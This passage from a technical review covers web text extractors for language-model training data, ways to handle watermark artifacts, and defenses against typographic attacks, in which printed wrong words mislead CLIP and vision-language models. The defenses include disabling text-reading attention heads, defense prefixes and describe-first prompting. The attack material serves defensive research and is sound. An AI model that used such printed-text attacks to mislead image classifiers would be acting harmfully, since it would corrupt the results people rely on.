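| *DataComp-LM* (2024) | 1 billion | 20.7 | 24.1 | 24.5 | – |
| *FLUX* | 530 million | – | 40.9 | 43.3 | – |
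| Li and colleagues, average of three runs | 1 billion | – | 28.3 | 28.6 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | 1.5 billion | – | – | 49.7 | 50.8 |

As in the comparison described earlier, dedicated extractors did better than Common Crawl's own plain text. The differences between extractors are less certain, because repeated runs with the same extractor in Li's experiment had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points, about as large as the language model's advantage in the last row. They also depend on the choice of test. On the broader set of 53 tasks in *DataComp-LM*, Resiliparse scored 13.4, trafilatura 12.5 and Common Crawl's text 12.2.

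Speed often determines which text extractor is used. In *FLUX*, trafilatura took 47 hours to process 10,000 archive files, compared with under 7 for Resiliparse. *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for extractors, reports that those based on language models take 36 to 237 times as long per page as rule-based ones. Grouping pages by template avoids most of this extra time.

Strict filtering can also discard good text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) reports that using jusText instead of trafilatura and skipping the rule-based filters gave 57.4% more high-quality tokens, with marginal differences in accuracy. Li and colleagues combined the pages that survived filtering with any of three text extractors. This gave up to 71% more tokens at about the same benchmark scores, or 58% more after another round of deduplication.

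### Tables, code and lists

Average scores hide larger differences on structured text. Ma and colleagues measured how well each extractor preserved such text on 545 pages, where 1 is a perfect copy:

| Extractor | Code | Formulas | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Trafilatura | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Language model | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The same team built this test and the extractor, so the test may favor the language model. On an outside plain-text benchmark, the model scored 0.80, only slightly above trafilatura's 0.78.

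A less faithful copy of a page can be better training text. Resiliparse has the lowest fidelity score for tables because it separates cells only with spaces. Yet in Li's test of questions about tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's text scored 11.9, while the one trained on trafilatura's text scored 3.7. Trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells, which may hurt a model more than losing the layout. The model trained on jusText's text scored 1.6, and a model trained on no extra pages with tables scored 1.1, so the jusText model learned almost nothing from those pages.

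Li and colleagues gave a partly trained model extra web pages containing program code and tested it on short programming tasks. It solved 22.5% of them without the extra pages, 25.0% with pages extracted by Resiliparse, 24.0% with trafilatura and 21.4% with jusText. The jusText pages lowered the score, probably because jusText often deletes the code and leaves the text around it. Trafilatura keeps more of the code but can remove line breaks and indentation, which some languages need. When the team trained models from scratch, the extra pages did not help, regardless of the extractor.

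Lists have had less attention. Ma and colleagues show a page where trafilatura mishandles list items, but they do not score lists separately.

All of these studies judge the finished models mainly by benchmarks. The FineWeb paper acknowledges that its benchmarks are academic and were run on models not further trained to follow instructions. It also measures how well its models predict text from various sources, but to study a filter for educational content, not the removal of boilerplate. The scores don't show whether cleaner pages make a model less likely to add a cookie notice to an article or to react oddly to a stray heading mark. A direct test would train two models on the same pages, one with the boilerplate left in and one with it removed, and count how often each produces boilerplate when it continues an article.

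### Deleting, balancing or labeling

A developer who has found an artifact does not have to delete it. Consider again the photographer's tag on 20% of horse photos and 0.1% of all others, which multiplies the odds of "horse" by 200. A perfect detector would remove the shortcut, along with a fifth of the horse photos. But the best-tested watermark detector found only 52% of watermarks on web images. If a detector missed 48% of the tags in both groups, the tag would remain on 10.7% of the horse photos and 0.048% of the others:

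0.107 / 0.00048 ≈ 223

Deleting only some copies of a tag makes it rarer but no weaker as evidence where it remains. The model has fewer examples from which to learn the association, which may help.

Balancing targets the association itself. The developer could paste the tag onto other photos until 20% of them had it too, which would bring the ratio down to 1. This works well for a classifier with known categories but is harder with web captions, which have no fixed categories. It would be a bad idea for an image generator, which might then draw the tag on a fifth of its pictures.

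Developers can also balance a dataset by removing part of an overrepresented group. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this with pictures on plain white backgrounds, which are common in shop and stock photos. The pipeline keeps some of these pictures for the objects they show, but removes enough that they don't dominate the training data.

Developers can also keep a watermarked picture and label the watermark. The same pipeline flags pictures dominated by watermarks separately from pictures with a lot of text, so later stages can filter or caption each group differently. If captions mention watermarks, an image generator can learn to draw them only when prompted to.

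Detector errors also limit this method. Of the 955 hand-labeled web images, the detector did not flag 826, and 51 of those (6.2%) had a watermark. A generator that matched its training data would draw watermarks in about 6% of the pictures it made with the "clean" label, the same rate as if the developer had deleted every flagged picture. But with labeling, the model can still learn from the flagged pictures, more than half of which were clean.

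Dataset builders can label text and let later users decide what to filter out. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes RedPajama v2, which contains 84 unfiltered Common Crawl snapshots with the results of several earlier filters attached. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese pages, stores each page's title separately from its text so that developers can choose whether to include it.

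A label that goes into the training text itself can also steer the finished model, as web addresses do.

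## Reducing reliance on artifacts in a trained model

Developers can still change how a trained model processes an image, reword the prompt or edit the image first, though filtering the training data can no longer help. Some fixes, such as GlitchPatch for glitch tokens, do not change the model's weights. Most work on images concerns typographic attacks on CLIP, and researchers have located parts of that model that process written words.

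### Where CLIP reads

CLIP's vision transformers keep one list of numbers for each patch of a picture and another, called the class token, for the whole picture. The model compares only the final class token with captions. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between these lists. A head gives every patch a weight and copies more information from patches with higher weights.

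Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (*Dyslexify*, 2025) tested at which layer written words reach the class token. They printed a wrong category name on pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers (probes) on the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low at first, jumped in the second half and passed 99% by the last layer in every model.

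A probe on the class token misses information that is still in the patches. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that changes to early layers also made attacks less successful. The jump in probe accuracy therefore probably marks where heads copy the word into the class token, and the model may detect the word earlier. The paper's full method reduced the attack success rate for large text from 39.1% to 2.8%.

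To find these heads, Hufe's team added text to the bottom of 10,000 photos that had little other text. They scored each head by the share of its patch weight that went to the text:

T = weight on patches with text / weight on all patches

Most heads in the smallest model, ViT-B, showed no preference for text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the layers.

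### Switching off the reading heads

Dyslexify uses this ranking to decide which heads to disable:

1. Take the head with the highest remaining score and set its contribution to the class token to zero.
2. Measure accuracy on attacked and on ordinary pictures.
3. If accuracy on attacked pictures has not improved, switch the head back on and try the next one. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
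4. If ordinary accuracy is now at least 1 percentage point below the original model's, undo the change and stop. Otherwise, leave the head off and continue.

The procedure needs labeled pictures but does not train any weights. It switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in five CLIP models trained on LAION data. The table shows accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 pictures and, in the last column, on a test where the model matches a picture of a word to a short list of candidates:

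| Encoder | Heads switched off | Attacked, original | Attacked, heads off | Attacked, text blurred | Reading, original → heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
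| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Accuracy under attack rose by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures changed by less than 1 point. The largest loss on other ordinary pictures was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft.

The "text blurred" column gives results for a much simpler defense, in which OCR software finds the text and blurs it before CLIP receives the picture. This beat Dyslexify for every model and changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 points. But the OCR software has to run on every picture, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation once the heads are turned off.

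A high score shows only that a head gives weight to text. To test whether these heads cause the errors, Hufe and colleagues changed how much weight they gave to the patches. They set the weight on the class token to α and scaled the patch weights to add up to 1 − α. For example, if a head originally gives 10% of its weight to the class token, 60% to a word and 30% to the rest of the picture, then at α = 0.7 the word gets 20% and the rest of the picture gets 10%. Raising α in the selected heads made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective.

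Dyslexify also made WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, less vulnerable to misleading text. On one melanoma test, misleading text lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.4%. Without misleading text, the modified model scored 84.4%, slightly above the original's 84.1%. The gain was smaller on two datasets with seven or eight possible diagnoses, where accuracy with misleading text rose from about 20% to between 24% and 26%. The original model was right only 32% to 36% of the time on those datasets even without misleading text.

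### Projections and prefixes

Earlier repairs made changes outside the encoder's heads. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, trained a matrix that compresses CLIP's image and text representations from 512 numbers to 256. Training moved a photo's representation closer to that of the same photo with a word printed on it, and moved the representations of pictures of words away from those of the matching text. Half of the printed words were nonsense strings, so that the matrix would suppress spelling in general.

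This removed nearly all of the model's measured reading ability. The share of real words that it matched to their pictures fell from 76.3% to 1.4%. Accuracy on attacked ImageNet photos rose from 33.0% to 40.6%, but accuracy on ordinary photos fell from 56.7% to 50.4%.

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) trains only one new word vector, which goes before the category name in each label, as in "a photo of a [prefix] dog". The training loss rewards correct answers on attacked pictures and penalizes changes to the model's answers on ordinary pictures.

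They compared the two methods on the same small CLIP model. On real photos of attacks, the original model was right 46.8% of the time, which rose to 63.6% with the matrix and 64.5% with the prefix. Over ten ordinary datasets, the matrix lowered average accuracy from 61.6% to 49.5%, and the prefix lowered it only to 60.9%. The prefix also leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the model should read text as well as before when the labels omit the prefix. But the prefix cannot protect a large vision-language model, which normally doesn't use CLIP's text labels.

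### Finding the heads without training

A head can give a word a lot of weight without passing on much information about it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore look at what each head transfers. They draw many random directions in the head's output, on the theory that some will happen to line up with a concept such as written text. If patch j has weight Aⱼ and its contribution has strength Vⱼ along a direction, the head's total is F = Σ AⱼVⱼ. Slightly raising the head's preference for patch j changes F at the rate

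Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F)

Suppose a head gives 50% of its weight to a word, 30% to the sky and 20% to a dog, with strengths of 4, 1 and 1. Then F is 2.5, and the rates are 0.75 for the word, −0.45 for the sky and −0.30 for the dog. If all three strengths were 1, every rate would be zero, but Dyslexify's score would not change.

The method compares the average positive rate in patches with text to the average elsewhere. By default, it considers only the last fifth of the layers and selects heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's mean. It then sets α to 1 in those heads, so they pass nothing from the patches to the class token. The search uses 1,280 unlabeled pictures with added text and takes less than a minute per model. Dyslexify took about an hour for ViT-B with its full dataset, though Hufe's team found a much smaller sample gave similar results.

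A trained alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Developers can then turn down the features that respond to text, though this presumably also weakens the model's ability to read. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that 10% to 15% of the features in CLIP's deeper layers could steer the model. Liu's team reports that this method protects the model about as well as the prefix does.

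In a follow-up, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), Liu's team trained a similar dictionary for each head and used it to choose which heads to suppress. A "gated" version suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong for a picture without text. These are averages over five CLIP models:

| Repair | What developers train | Attacked pictures (RTA-100) | Ordinary pictures (ImageNet-100) |
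|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Defense prefix | One word vector | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify, as its developers report it | Nothing | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Random directions | Nothing | 71.7% | 81.0% |
| Dictionary for each head | Dictionaries | 70.8% | 81.1% |
| Dictionary for each head, gated | Dictionaries | 69.4% | 81.2% |

The dictionaries did not improve on random directions here. They do offer another way to find text heads without added text, because the pictures that most activate a text feature tend to have only text in common. Selecting heads this way gave 69.9% on attacked pictures and 80.5% on ordinary ones.

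The choice of heads matters in CLIP. When Liu and colleagues suppressed random sets of late heads instead, average accuracy under attack changed by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model. Ordinary accuracy fell by an average of 4 to 12 points.

### Small gains inside large vision-language models

The same repair helps large vision-language models much less. Because these models use the patch outputs, Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' entire output to zero. They tested seven models on attacked questions from the *Read or Ignore?* benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL and by 1.5 to 1.7 for Gemma 3, but by only 0.0 to 0.2 for InternVL3.5.

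The follow-up also casts doubt on whether finding the right heads produced these gains. In Gemma 3, switching off random heads from the same layers worked about as well on the easy and medium questions. Switching off the selected heads worked better only on the hard ones, with 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. The word may still reach the language model through the patches, as with the sturdier encoder that failed to protect LLaVA.

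### Asking for a description first

A user who cannot change the model can change the prompt. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* tested this on 1,570 pictures, with questions about objects, colors, numbers of things and common sense. Each attacked picture had a wrong answer printed on it. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost under attack:

| Prompt | LLaVA 1.5 | LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | InstructBLIP |
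|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 42.3 | 32.8 | 27.1 |
| Focus on visual aspects, answer directly | 31.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Describe the picture, then answer | 19.7 | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| Describe it, add missed details, then answer | 18.2 | 11.3 | 13.0 |
| The same, "unaffected by typographic texts" | 13.9 | – | – |

The two-step description raised LLaVA 1.5's accuracy under attack from 45.2% to 74.0% and its ordinary accuracy from 87.3% to 92.3%. A likely reason is that the model answers partly from its own description, which contains more about the scene than the printed word does. With this method, attacks still lowered accuracy on counting questions by 20 points. The method also lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy on ordinary color questions from 86.2% to 80.0%.

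More detailed labels also help CLIP. The same researchers added options such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it", much like the prompts that describe logos. This raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one. A defender would first need OCR software to read the word.

These models are several years old, and the results may not apply to newer ones. In the earlier test with AI-generated pictures, reasoning before answering usually made newer models easier to mislead, although reasoning is not the same as describing the scene.

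*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) moves the instruction into the vision encoder. Users can tell the encoder to represent either the text or the rest of the picture, and telling it to ignore text made it more robust to attacks.

Lu and colleagues instead edit the picture, which also works with closed models. Their defense finds text that seems to affect the answer and makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text with different irrelevant words in each. It then checks whether the model gives the same answer to both copies. On four models, the defense had a recovery rate of 68% to 75% and a harm rate of about 1% or less.

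### What a repair for words leaves behind

Removing a model's ability to read text makes sense for a skin-lesion classifier, because the diagnosis does not depend on words in the photo, but it would ruin a model that processes documents. Even some medical models may need to read a little text, such as the "R" that marks the right side on an X-ray.

Gating spares pictures without text, but it doesn't solve this problem because it suppresses the heads when text appears, which is when a model needs them to read documents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method sacrifices legitimate reading and leave measuring the loss to future work. A capable language model may offer a better compromise, as the larger LLaVA models did in tests by Westerhoff and colleagues.

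These repairs may also work on some watermarks. Dyslexify's top-ranked head in ViT-B responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet photos, and some text features in the follow-up responded to stock-photo watermarks. In ViT-B, scrambled characters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, so the heads seem to detect the look of writing more than its meaning.

Suppressing the text heads is less likely to work for logos without words. In the larger ViT-H, patterns and plain shapes were poor predictors of which heads mattered for attacks, so the link between a medical symbol and "senior" would probably remain.

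The attack tests use words that name a wrong answer. The carton watermark, though also made of text, misleads models because of the photos it appeared on in training. Neither Dyslexify nor the random-direction method has been tried on ImageNet-W. Such a test could show whether switching off the text heads also weakens the learned association between the watermark and cartons.
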